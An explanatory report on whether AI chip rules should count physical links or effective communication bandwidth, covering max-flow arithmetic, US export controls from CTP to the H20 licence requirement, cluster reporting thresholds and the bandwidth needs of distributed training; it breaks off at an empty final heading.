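# Physical wiring or effective communication capability as the quantity an AI chip rule governs

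## What is the difference between a link and the ability to communicate?

Developers train large AI models on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips that exchange data at high speed throughout training. Governments and researchers have therefore considered rules on how chips are connected, as well as on the chips themselves. Such a rule can govern wiring, meaning whether a physical link joins two chips, or effective communication capability, meaning how fast two chips can exchange data by any route open to them. The two usually go together, because engineers lay cables where they want fast communication. But one can exist without the other, and an operator who wants to escape a rule has a reason to separate them.

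The chips in question are accelerators, built for AI calculation. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) made for data centres.

### Why training needs many chips

A single accelerator has too little memory for a large model and would take far too long to train it. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to divide the work among several accelerators, each with its own kind of traffic.

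In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the data. After each step, the chips combine their gradients, the corrections each copy has calculated for the model's parameters. If the chips pass partial sums around a ring, each sends 2(d − 1)/d times the size of the gradients, where d is the number of copies. For eight copies of a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, every chip sends 35 gigabytes per step.

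Pipeline parallelism gives each chip some of the model's layers, and intermediate results pass between chips that hold neighbouring layers. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across a group of chips, which must then combine their partial results four times per layer. Expert parallelism suits models in which only a few sub-networks, called experts, process each piece of text. It places the experts on different chips, so any chip may have to send data to any other before and after each expert layer.

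Developers combine these methods, which produce very different amounts of traffic. In the models of 39 to 145 billion parameters that Li and colleagues examined, tensor parallelism produced more than 99% of the traffic. They also analysed production training jobs for five models on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication took up to 20% of each step's time for one model and up to 55% for another.

### The routes out of a chip

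Data can leave a modern GPU through three kinds of port. Shen, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *FlexLink*, list them for the servers in common use:

- A chip-to-chip link, such as NVLink from the chip designer NVIDIA, carries data between GPUs at the highest speed.
- PCIe, a general-purpose standard for connecting computer parts, joins the GPU to its host processor and, through the host's memory, to the other GPUs in the server.
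- A network card connects the GPU to other servers. The cards in AI clusters can write straight into the memory of a distant machine without occupying its processor.

Bandwidth is the amount of data moved per second. Manufacturers usually add both directions together, but the table gives one direction only, in gigabytes per second (GB/s) for each GPU. Network speeds are often given in gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and 8 Gbit/s equals 1 GB/s.

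| GPU | Chip-to-chip link | Link to host processor | Network card |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 200 | 64 | 50 |
| H100 | 450 | 64 | 50 |
| GB300 | 900 | 200 | 100 |
| Rubin | 1,500–1,800 | 450 | 200–225 |

The first three rows halve the figures that Shen and colleagues give for typical servers; other configurations exist. The table gives ranges for Rubin, NVIDIA's current generation, because the company's own documents differ. NVIDIA's overview of NVLink generations lists 3,600 GB/s in both directions combined and marks its specifications as preliminary, while the specification for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, lists 3,000. The same specification lists 450 GB/s of networking per GPU in both directions combined, while an NVIDIA post on the platform gives 1.6 terabits per second of network card bandwidth per GPU, or 200 GB/s one way. Two Rubin GPUs share a proprietary host link,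 and the table assumes they split it equally. A full-width PCIe 6.0 connection would be slower, at 128 GB/s each way, of which about 118 is usable according to the technical note *PCIe Gen6*.

Adding up a row does not always give the total that a chip can send. In an H100 server, traffic to the network card and to the host processor leaves the GPU over the same PCIe connection, so the two routes together carry 64 GB/s, not 114. The whole GPU can therefore send at most 514 GB/s. On the GB300 the paths are separate, so the sum of the row, 1,200 GB/s, is the total.

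Most large systems also contain switches, which relay data between chips by receiving it on one port and forwarding it through another. *ForestColl* (Zhao, Maleki and colleagues, 2024) compares NVIDIA's DGX A100, in which every GPU connects to switches, with a server whose AMD MI250 accelerators connect directly to one another. Both servers have a fast network inside the box and a slow one outside it. Each GPU gets 300 GB/s inside and 25 GB/s outside in the NVIDIA server, and 350 GB/s inside and 16 GB/s outside in the AMD server.

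### Bandwidth and delay

A route also has a delay, the time that passes before the first data arrive. In the standard model, which Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026), in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, set out before testing its limits, a transfer takes

time = α + S/B

where α is the fixed delay, S the size of the message and B the bandwidth. Ganjihal (2026), in *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference*, gives typical delays for a cluster of H100s: under 1 microsecond over NVLink, about 2 over PCIe, about 5 between servers on InfiniBand (a fast network standard) and about 100 between data centres. Light travels roughly 20 km through glass fibre in 100 microseconds, so the last figure fits neighbouring sites and not distant ones.

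Over InfiniBand at 50 GB/s, a 250-kilobyte message takes 5 microseconds to transfer, which is as long as the fixed delay. A gigabyte takes 20 milliseconds, so the delay is negligible. Chips that exchange gradients in large blocks therefore depend mainly on bandwidth, while chips that exchange small results many times per step also depend on delay.

Actual rates fall below the published ones. For planning, Ganjihal assumes 25 GB/s on an InfiniBand link with a nominal 50 GB/s, but this figure is not a measurement. Devraj and colleagues measured roughly 300,000 exchanges in four language models and found that GPUs with identical work arrive at the same exchange hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. The early GPUs have to wait, and in a group of eight this can take up nearly 40% of the communication time in tensor parallelism. A faster link does not shorten the wait. A capability calculated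 from link speeds is therefore an upper limit on what a training run will get.

### Wiring, capability and traffic

Two chips are wired together if a cable or circuit trace joins them with no active device in between. A rule may count only one type of link, but whether a pair is wired is still a yes-or-no question, and the answer stays the same until somebody moves a cable.

The effective communication capability from chip A to chip B is the maximum flow, the highest rate at which A can send data to B over all paths at once. The calculation treats the network as a set of nodes (chips, switches, and host processors) connected by links, each with a bandwidth. No link may carry more than its bandwidth, and every node between A and B must pass on exactly what it receives.

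The mathematics comes from a railway problem. In *Maximal Flow Through a Network*, Ford and Fulkerson look for the largest steady flow between two cities over a rail network in which each link has a capacity. Their solution uses cuts, which are sets of links whose removal separates the origin from the destination. The total capacity of any cut limits the flow. In *Notes on Linear Programming*, Ford and Fulkerson (1954) proved that the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of any cut. The lecture notes *Maximum Flows and Minimum Cuts* (2005) reproduce a 1955 diagram of the railways of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, on which the maximum flow and the capacity of the bottleneck are both 163,000 tons.

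A network of four nodes is enough to show the result. Chips A and B are linked directly at 40 GB/s. A is also linked to node C at 200 GB/s and to node D at 60 GB/s. C is linked to B at 150 GB/s, D to B at 100 GB/s, and C to D at 30 GB/s. Each figure is the link's bandwidth in each direction. Four cuts separate A from B, because C and D can each be on either side.

| Nodes on A's side | Bandwidth of the links that cross to B's side | Total (GB/s) |
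|---|---|---|
| A | 40 + 200 + 60 | 300 |
| A, C | 40 + 60 + 150 + 30 | 280 |
| A, D | 40 + 200 + 100 + 30 | 370 |
| A, C, D | 40 + 150 + 100 | 290 |

The smallest cut between A and B is 280 GB/s, and A can send B that much. A sends 40 GB/s directly to B, 180 to C and 60 to D. C forwards 150 to B and 30 to D, and D forwards its combined 90 to B. If an inspector removes the direct link, the answer to the wiring question changes from yes to no, but the capability falls only from 280 to 240 GB/s.

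The same reasoning applies to groups of chips, with some care. Zhao and colleagues analyze two boxes of four GPUs each. Every GPU has one link of bandwidth b to a switch between the boxes and a link ten times as fast inside its own box. Each GPU starts with an eighth of the data and must end up with all of it, so half the data must leave each box through its four slow links. If the data totals 8 gigabytes and b is 25 GB/s, that takes at least 40 milliseconds, however fast the links inside the boxes are. The number of ways to cut a network in two grows exponentially with its size, so checking every cut is impractical. Both Zhao and colleagues and *MCCL* (2026), a design for GPU communication software, use maximum-flow calculations to find the cuts that matter.

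Bandwidth figures for single pairs can't be added to get a group's total, because the pairs share links. A Rubin GPU that can send 1,800 GB/s to any one partner can send only about 25 GB/s to each of 71 partners at the same time. When many pairs communicate at once, the smallest cut still sets an upper limit, but the achievable total may be lower. The achievable rate may also be below the smallest cut when a rule counts only paths within a stated delay. A rule should exclude slower paths if they are useless for the activity it concerns.

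Traffic, the data that chips actually send, differs from both wiring and capability, though it is easily confused with capability. Li and colleagues trained a 39-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, dividing the work in two different ways. Which pairs of GPUs exchanged data depended on the division, and many pairs exchanged none. Software can record these patterns during operation. In *MCCL*, each GPU fills in its own row of a table, which gives a live picture of the network. But a lack of traffic between two GPUs is weak evidence of how much they could exchange. Shen and colleagues observed that NVIDIA's standard communication library sends everything inside a server over NVLink and leaves PCIe idle. When they moved between 2 and 22% of the traffic on an eight-GPU H800 server to the idle routes, the bandwidth of group exchanges rose by up to 27%, a capability that the earlier traffic had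 not shown.

A link can also exist and provide little or no capability. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss chips that check each other's cryptographic identity before exchanging data and that shut down communication when an authority lowers the permitted number of partners. The cable would stay in place but carry no data. A real but milder case is the H800, which NVIDIA made to comply with restrictions in certain markets. Its NVLink runs at 200 GB/s in each direction, compared with 450 GB/s on the H100. A test for the presence of NVLink would not distinguish the two chips. The slower link is still quite useful, since it is four times as fast as the network card beside it.

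GPUs in NVIDIA's large racks normally communicate without direct links to each other. According to NVIDIA, switch trays and about 5,000 cables let any of the 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack reach any other with the same delay and bandwidth. The rack is one of the most tightly connected AI systems on sale, but none of its 2,556 possible pairs of GPUs has a direct link, because the cables lead to switches.

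### What a rule may be for

O'Gara and colleagues discuss three purposes that hardware mechanisms of this kind could serve. Each calls for different information.

The first aim is to stop unauthorised parties from assembling large clusters. One option is a fixed pod, a set of chips with fast links among themselves and very little bandwidth to anything outside. Another is an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on the bandwidth between them. Communication capability is the relevant quantity for this aim, because a single fast route left open can undo the restriction. O'Gara and colleagues note that an operator could send data through PCIe and the host processor when the direct links are closed, with some loss of performance. A ban on one type of link would still work if every remaining route were too slow for joint training, but whether they are too slow is a question of capability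 and depends on how much bandwidth the training method needs.

A government may instead want clusters to be reportable, so that a developer cannot declare only half of its chips. Capability alone is too broad a test for this, because every chip in a data centre can reach every other at some speed over the ordinary network. A rule without a speed threshold would cover the whole building even if a training run used only a small part of it. Traffic records identify the chips that took part. A wiring plan is less useful, but it gives an auditor a stable inventory to check for missing devices.

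The third purpose is to let owners prove where their chips are, for instance to show that nobody has diverted them to a country under export controls. In one method, a chip answers a signed challenge from a server at a known place, and the response time limits how far away the chip can be. A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within about 150 km, because the signal must travel both ways and can't go faster than light. Bandwidth between chips hardly matters here. An owner may need to prove the location of a chip that has no fast link to any other, and a direct link helps only if it connects the chip to a device whose position the verifier already knows.

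## Which chip rules have counted links or link speed, and how did they fare?

Most of the legal texts that count connections between processors are US export controls. The Commerce Department lists goods under codes called Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs), and exporting a listed item to certain countries requires a licence. The exporter has to classify the product before shipping it, usually from its specifications, and may not yet know what network the buyer will build. Export controls therefore tend to count properties of the product, even though the links that matter for training are often made after the sale.

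### Composite theoretical performance

Until 2006 the computer controls rested on a measure called composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US list in a version from about 2001, gives the calculation and covers computers above 6,500 Mtops. The exporter rated each processor separately and then added the ratings, with a discount for every processor after the fastest:

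CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + ... + Cₙ × TPₙ

TP is the rating of one processor and C is its discount factor. For processors that shared memory, C was 0.75. If data channels joined them instead, C also depended on k, a measure of channel speed. C was then 0.75k for the 2nd to 32nd processors, 0.60k for the 33rd to 64th, 0.45k for the 65th to 256th and 0.30k after that. To find k, the exporter added up the maximum data rates of all channels connected to a processor and divided by 20 MB/s, up to a maximum of 1. The formula omitted k for the 2nd to 12th processors if their ratings were above 50 Mtops.

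Suppose a machine has 64 processors of 200 Mtops each, with no shared memory. The total then depends on the connections as follows.

| What joins the processors | CTP (Mtops) | Above 6,500? |
|---|---|---|
| Data channels, 10 MB/s per processor | 5,270 | No |
| Data channels, 20 MB/s per processor | 8,690 | Yes |
| Data channels, 2,000 MB/s per processor | 8,690 | Yes |
| A local area network | 200 for each processor | No |

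Between the first two rows, the formula works like a capability rule, since faster channels push the same processors over the threshold. Above 20 MB/s, speed makes no difference. The last row comes from a note under which exporters did not add up processors joined by local or wide area networks, or by "any communication interconnection implemented by" software. Because this exclusion depended on the type of link, a cluster on an ordinary network escaped aggregation however fast the network was, and the formula missed the machines that buyers could most easily assemble themselves.

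Officials also had to keep raising the performance threshold. It stood at 260 Mtops until 1998, then rose to 2,000, and had reached 6,500 by the 2001 list. Exports under a licence exception had separate ceilings. The Bureau of Export Administration, then the agency in charge, raised one of them to 45,000 Mtops for a middle tier of countries in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), because computers had improved. Officials sometimes lost track of the figures, and overlooked one of 500 Mtops in a licensing provision through several of these increases.

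### Equipment that joins computers

CTP described a computer as sold. In the 2001 list, a separate entry, ECCN 4A003.g, covered equipment "specially designed to provide external interconnection" of digital computers at more than 1.25 GB/s. The entry did not specify whether that speed counted one direction or both.

Much of the entry's reach was lost to its exclusions, which covered internal interconnections such as backplanes and buses, passive interconnection equipment, "network access controllers" and "communication channel controllers". Plain cables, which a wiring rule would count, are passive and so were excluded. Network cards were probably excluded too, as network access controllers. The entry still applied mainly to purpose-built active equipment between machines, and two licence exceptions, one for civil users, were available even for that equipment.

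A lower tier of the list, which mattered for only a handful of countries, came closer to regulating link count and link speed alone. ECCN 4A994.c covered electronic assemblies designed for groups of 16 or more processing elements, or assemblies whose channels to other processors had a combined data rate above 40 MB/s. ECCN 3A991.a.3 covered microprocessors with more than one port for a "direct external interconnection" to parallel microprocessors at 2.5 MB/s. The second entry is close to a wiring rule, because it counts ports for direct links and sets only a low minimum speed. It was still on the list in October 2022, when the rulemaking that reprinted it also introduced a speed threshold for AI chips that was 240,000 times as high.

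A later, more exact wording of 4A003.g covered "unidirectional data rates exceeding 2,0 Gbyte/s per link". This made clear that the limit applied to the data rate in one direction, but traffic could easily be split across links to stay under it. For example, ten links of 1.9 GB/s carry 19 GB/s together, and none of them exceeds the limit.

### Why interconnect speed left the formula in 2006

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to replace CTP. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, made the US change in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The Bureau said the old formula was hard to calculate and gave credit for short calculations that cheap processors had become able to do quickly, which overstated the scientific capability of such machines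 by up to a factor of two. It also said the formula failed to separate clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to long rows of numbers and which the Bureau considered more important for national security.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), adds up the processors' peak rates of 64-bit calculation, weighted by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. It does not include interconnect speed. The threshold was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, equivalent to 0.83 trillion unweighted operations per second on vector processors or 2.5 trillion on others.

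Others had proposed keeping interconnects in the formula, and even giving them more weight. Since 1999 the suggestions had ranged from a simple count of processors to formulas with memory or interconnect bandwidth. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, all of them "raised definitional problems" or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did. These objections were about administering such a formula, and the Bureau didn't claim that interconnects were irrelevant to performance. Its own weights of 0.9 and 0.3 roughly approximated the efficiency that real machines achieved on representative applications.

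The new threshold also left some computing power uncontrolled because buyers could already get it without American permission. When the Bureau set the threshold, it considered the Chinese clusters of commodity parts that already appeared on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers.

### October 2022: 600 GB/s over all ports

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) brought interconnect speed back into the controls. It created ECCN 3A090 for advanced chips and required a licence to send them to China. The entry covered a chip only if it met both a performance threshold and a data-rate threshold. The performance threshold was a score of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800. The data-rate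 threshold was an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" of at least 600 GB/s.

In that phrase, "bidirectional" means that both directions count, so 600 GB/s means at most 300 GB/s out of the chip if the ports are symmetrical. "All inputs and outputs" included the connection to the host processor as well as the chip-to-chip links, but the entry excluded traffic to volatile memory, the chip's working memory. It also covered chips that "are programmable to have" the stated rate, so a maker could not comply by using a software setting to lower the rate if a buyer could reverse it. Exporters had to use the highest rate that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so no one had to test the chip in a laboratory.

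The 2022 test counted the total bandwidth of all a chip's ports, which limits how fast the chip can exchange data with anything outside it, by any route. For a single chip, this made the test much harder to evade than a ban on one type of link would have been. A maker who removed NVLink and put the same bandwidth on another port would not have changed the total.

The test was less relevant to groups of chips. A buyer could connect any number of chips that each fell just under 600 GB/s, and the total bandwidth out of a group grows with its size unless the network is the bottleneck. The test also didn't depend on whether two particular chips were linked, or on how fast they could exchange data in the buyer's network. A port-speed threshold like this measures a chip's potential to communicate but ignores the network, which determines how much of that potential a buyer can use.

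The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which answered public comments on the first version, made two of these limits explicit. First, ECCN 3A090 and its companion for computers, 4A090, depended on the performance of a single chip, whereas the older APP measure described several chips together. Second, the Bureau had not meant to cover telecommunications equipment, so a router or switch that met the parameters would fall outside the rule. The limit on interconnect speed therefore did not apply to the devices that make most of the connections in a large cluster. Networking equipment could still need a licence if it was for building or operating a supercomputer in China, depending on what the exporter knew.

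Defining the boundary of the chip was another difficulty. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that US export rules define an integrated circuit broadly enough to include several packaged chips on one circuit board. This stops a maker from dividing a powerful processor into small pieces that each stay below the performance threshold. But when a whole board counts as one circuit, links between its chips are no longer inputs or outputs, so a port count leaves out their bandwidth.

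Companies noticed the ambiguity. One commenter asked the Bureau to define the aggregate transfer rate and explain how to calculate it over all inputs and outputs. Another observed that programmable chips have no inherent communication or calculation capability until someone configures them.

### The A800 and the H800

NVIDIA's best data-centre chips at the time, the A100 and H100, exceeded both thresholds. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800 for China, which kept the performance but had less link bandwidth. The table applies the 2022 and 2023 tests to these four chips and to the H20, which NVIDIA designed after the rule changed. The figures come from NVIDIA's published specifications for the versions with NVLink. Bandwidth is the sum of NVLink and PCIe bandwidth in both directions.

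| Chip | Performance score | Ports, both directions (GB/s) | Licence for China, 2022 test | Licence for China, 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 1,028 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 528 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 1,028 | No | No |

The H800 had half the port bandwidth of the H100, but its performance score was more than three times the control threshold. The rule covered only chips that met both its performance and bandwidth thresholds, so a chip with bandwidth below 600 GB/s was exempt whatever its score. Selling the H800 in China was therefore lawful. The bandwidth threshold had still worked in a narrow sense, because the chips on sale in China had slower links than those sold elsewhere.

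The 600 GB/s limit had not achieved what the Bureau wanted. CSET reports the agency's view that chips such as the H800 could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". No published experiment supports that judgement, though the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a prominent model on H800s. If the judgement is right, 600 GB/s was well above the speed below which links start to hinder training. A lower limit might still have worked. A limit of 100 GB/s, for example, would have given NVIDIA a harder choice.

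### October 2023: performance density

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the bandwidth test. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), attributes the decision to public comments, recent technical developments and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. In the new rule, the Bureau mistakenly tells a commenter who wanted a definition of the transfer rate that it "retains this parameter". The press release and the new thresholds make clear that it removed the parameter.

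Without the bandwidth condition, a performance score of 4,800 was enough to control a data-centre chip, so the rule immediately covered the A800 and H800. But the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* quotes the Bureau's concern that customers might get round a performance threshold by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller" chips. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, gives this concern as the reason for the new parameter, performance density.

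Performance density is the performance score divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic made with modern transistor designs. It indicates how advanced a chip is. According to CSET, a data-centre chip needs a regular licence if its score is at least 4,800, or if its score is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. For chips in a middle band, exporters need only notify the Bureau before exporting to China, and the government then decides whether a licence is necessary. The band covers scores from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and scores of 1,600 or more with a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

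Three data-centre chips that each score 2,000 calculate equally fast, but the rule treats them differently depending on their logic area. A chip with 300 square millimetres of logic has a density of 6.7 and needs a licence. One with 500 square millimetres has a density of 4.0 and falls into the middle band. One with 700 square millimetres has a density of 2.9, and its maker can sell it freely. The largest chip is the least efficient way to get that performance, so a cluster built from it will cost more to make and probably to run.

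Performance density is a reasonable thing to regulate because it stays the same whatever network a chip joins. A regulator that can't control how buyers connect chips can still control the quality of each one. A buyer who makes up for poor chips by using more of them has to pay for more silicon, power and networking. Exporters can also calculate density from a chip's performance and dimensions, without deciding which ports to count.

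Dropping the bandwidth condition in 2023 brought more chips under the rule. The condition had excluded fast gaming chips, since these generally have no high-speed links to other chips. To distinguish gaming chips from data-centre chips, the Bureau instead considered whether a maker had "designed or marketed" the chip for data centres. A gaming chip with a score of 4,800 or more still fell within the notification band, and CSET gives NVIDIA's RTX 4090 as an example for exports to China. CSET's analysis of more than 100 chips found that the new rule extended well beyond those needed to train the most advanced models.

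Interconnects still played a role. According to CSET, a socket for a high-bandwidth connection is one of the features that can mark a chip as designed for data centres. The interconnect, previously measured by its speed in GB/s, became evidence of the product's purpose, which is closer to a wiring test than to a capability test.

### Clusters instead of chips

An export rule for chips can't distinguish a warehouse of unconnected processors from a working supercomputer. The October 2022 package therefore also restricted exports for use in Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance, or 200 of 32-bit performance, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The definition doesn't mention links or bandwidth. It limits volume instead, presumably because a supercomputer's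 parts have to be near each other to communicate quickly.

This was difficult for exporters, as one of them told the Bureau in comments on the rule. An installation below the threshold on the day of the sale may cross it later if the operator adds equipment from other suppliers without telling the exporter. A signed statement from the buyer describes the installation on one date only. The same objection applies to any rule about finished clusters, including one that counts bandwidth.

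Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used network speed to help define which large computing clusters companies had to report to the government, with their location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and could together perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. Reaching that rate takes roughly 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, or 100,000 at 16-bit.

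"Transitively connected" means that if machine A has a fast connection to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct connection. This correctly includes machines linked through switches and other relays, but a chain of fast connections does not guarantee high bandwidth between the groups at its ends. For example, two halls in one data centre might each have 3,500 servers of eight H100s on a 400 Gbit/s network, with a single 200 Gbit/s cable between the halls. At 8-bit precision, each hall performs about 0.55 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is below the reporting threshold. Together they exceed it, and the one cable makes them a single cluster. Yet the 56,000 GPUs can move only 25 GB/s in each direction between the halls, half of what a single H100 can send through its own network card.

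The opposite error is also possible. If the 100 Gbit/s limit applied to each link, an operator could have joined the halls with a thousand cables of exactly 100 Gbit/s, carrying 12,500 GB/s each way, without any cable being "over" the limit. If the limit applied to all the networking between two machines or groups, the cables' combined capacity would exceed it. The order did not make clear which reading was right.

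In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation that would make this reporting regular and raise the threshold to 300 Gbit/s. The single 200 Gbit/s cable would no longer have counted as joining the two halls. If the threshold applied to each link separately, it would have excluded the 200 Gbit/s network of the older DGX A100 but still covered the 400 Gbit/s network of an H100 server.

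These loose definitions were tolerable for a reporting duty, because a company covered needlessly had to fill in a form, whereas a mistaken export classification can block a sale or let a restricted chip through. How well the definition would have worked is unknown, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule.

### The H20 and the return of bandwidth

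The H20, NVIDIA's next chip for China, reversed the H800's compromise. Because the rule no longer counted bandwidth, the H20 kept the H100's full NVLink speed but gave up most of the H100's calculating speed. Its performance score of 2,368 is 32 points below the start of the notification band. Its density is 2.9, based on a logic area of about 814 square millimetres, and the other part of the band starts at 3.2. These margins are narrow enough that they are probably deliberate.

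In April 2025 NVIDIA disclosed to investors that the US government had imposed a licence requirement on the H20 and any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was worried that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. It notified NVIDIA of the requirement directly and did not publish a new threshold in GB/s.

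This wording makes an existing product, the H20, the standard. Nobody outside the government knows how to weigh one kind of bandwidth against the other in a "combination", so competitors are less certain how far below the H20 they must go. That makes it harder to design a chip just under the line, but also harder to classify one honestly. The barrier was short-lived, as the government had begun to grant licences for the H20 by August 2025.

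In January 2026, a Bureau rule moved applications to export chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, subject to conditions, for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The 2023 thresholds still determined which chips needed a licence. NVIDIA's H200 qualifies for case-by-case review, with a score of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and its NVLink is as fast as the H100's. The memory bandwidth limit affects how quickly a chip can read its own data, but the rule's test for case-by-case review does not limit how quickly chips exchange data with each other, so a maker could double a chip's NVLink bandwidth and still qualify.

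## How fast must chips exchange data to train a model together?

The 600 GB/s threshold of 2022 was probably too high to hinder training much. To set a better one, regulators would have to start from how much data the chips exchange during training, how often they exchange it, and how long they can wait for it.

### Traffic and delay for each way of dividing the work

The four ways of dividing the work differ in how often the chips exchange data and in how much a delay costs them.

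| Method | What a chip sends | How often | Cost of a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results of every layer | Four exchanges per layer for each small batch of text | High, because the chips wait for every exchange |
| Expert parallelism | Intermediate results, to the chips that hold the chosen experts and back | Four exchanges per expert layer | High, unless other calculation fills the time |
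| Pipeline parallelism | Intermediate results at the boundary between two groups of layers | Once forwards and once backwards for each small batch | Moderate, because chips can work on other batches |
| Data parallelism | Gradients for all parameters | Once per step, or less often | Low |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters in 80 layers. Between layers, the model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, the intermediate result for a text of 2,048 tokens takes up 34 MB.

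If eight chips share every layer by tensor parallelism, they make 320 exchanges for that one text, and each chip sends about 19 GB. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations per second, a plausible rate for an H100, the calculation takes 0.28 seconds. Chips usually can't calculate during these exchanges, as Li and colleagues point out, so the exchanges add 0.04 seconds over NVLink at 450 GB/s, or 0.38 seconds over network cards at 50 GB/s. If half the chips were 1,000 km away, the exchanges would add at least 1.6 seconds even with unlimited bandwidth, because light takes 5 milliseconds to travel that far in fibre and the chips would have to wait for it 320 times.

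Pipeline parallelism sends far less data. If one site holds the first 40 layers and another the last 40, each sends the other a single 34 MB result. Large models have an advantage here because, as Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains, widening a model increases the data to send in proportion to its width, but the computation in proportion to the square of its width.

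In expert parallelism, the traffic depends on which experts process each token. Cursor's *Mixture of Kittens*, an engineering post from a maker of AI coding software, gives the example of 256 experts spread over 64 chips and says that exchanging data can take as long as the calculation. According to NVIDIA, which sells equipment for such exchanges, small delays build up over the layers until the chips can no longer cover them by calculating at the same time.

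Data parallelism is the form of parallelism least slowed by distance. NVIDIA trained the 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on about 3,000 GPUs in two data centres roughly 1,000 km apart, at over 96% of the speed it had measured in a single data centre. This is better evidence that training can tolerate delay than that it can tolerate low bandwidth, since a company can lease a lot of fibre between two sites. Low bandwidth can slow training greatly. In *Network and Storage Benchmarks for LLM Training on the Cloud*, the blogger maknee found that further training of two existing models ran about ten times faster on InfiniBand than on standard Ethernet.

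A developer with limited bandwidth can keep tensor and expert parallelism inside groups of well-connected chips and use data or pipeline parallelism between the groups. A capability rule then has to limit the speed between groups.

### The arithmetic of one synchronisation

Suppose N workers, each a single chip or a group of chips, hold copies of the same model. They can combine their gradients by ring all-reduce, in which the workers form a ring and each cuts its gradients into N equal pieces. In each of the first N − 1 rounds, every worker passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values. Each worker then holds one fully summed piece, and another N − 1 rounds pass these pieces to all the workers. Every worker sends 1/N of the gradients per round, for a total of 2(N − 1)/N times their full size, or nearly twice their size when N is large. A model with 70 billion parameters has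 140 GB of gradients at two bytes each, so with many workers, each sends about 280 GB per synchronisation. That takes 5.6 seconds at 50 GB/s and about 3.2 days at 1 MB/s.

Whether 5.6 seconds is a problem depends on how often the exchange happens and whether the chips can calculate in the meantime. The table assumes 10 seconds of calculation per step. In the middle column, workers send data continuously while they calculate, so each exchange only has to finish before the next one begins. In the last column, they stop calculating to exchange data, and the developer accepts training that takes 10% longer. All rates are per worker in one direction.

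| Synchronisation | Exchange during calculation | Exchange in a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 28 GB/s | 280 GB/s |
| Every 500 steps | 56 MB/s | 560 MB/s |
| Every 500 steps, compressed to 4 bits per value | 14 MB/s | 140 MB/s |

The highest rate in the table is 20,000 times the lowest, for the same model on the same chips. The lowest is 112 Mbit/s, about twice the 60 Mbit/s that Epoch AI gives as a typical home internet upload speed.

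The number of parameters has less influence on the required rate than one might expect. Doubling it doubles the gradients, but it also doubles the calculation per token, so the workers have twice as long to send them. If the exchange runs during calculation, the two effects cancel:

rate needed = b × C / (3 × T × H)

Here b is the number of bytes per gradient value, C the operations a worker performs per second, T the tokens it processes per step, and H the number of steps between synchronisations. The 3 comes from dividing the six operations per parameter and token by the factor of 2 in the ring formula. Faster workers need faster connections, and so do more workers if the total amount of text per step stays the same, because each worker then processes fewer tokens. Increasing the text per step avoids this, but beyond some point it uses data less efficiently. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks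 to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data will limit training runs above 2 × 10²⁸ operations, and considers a steep increase in the text per step as a possible way to avoid that limit.

Larger models do need more memory. Standard training methods store about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 TB for 70 billion parameters, which fills 14 H100s. Those 14 chips form a single worker and must still exchange data quickly at every step. Synchronising workers less often reduces the bandwidth needed between them, but not between the chips within each worker.

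### Training with rare synchronisation

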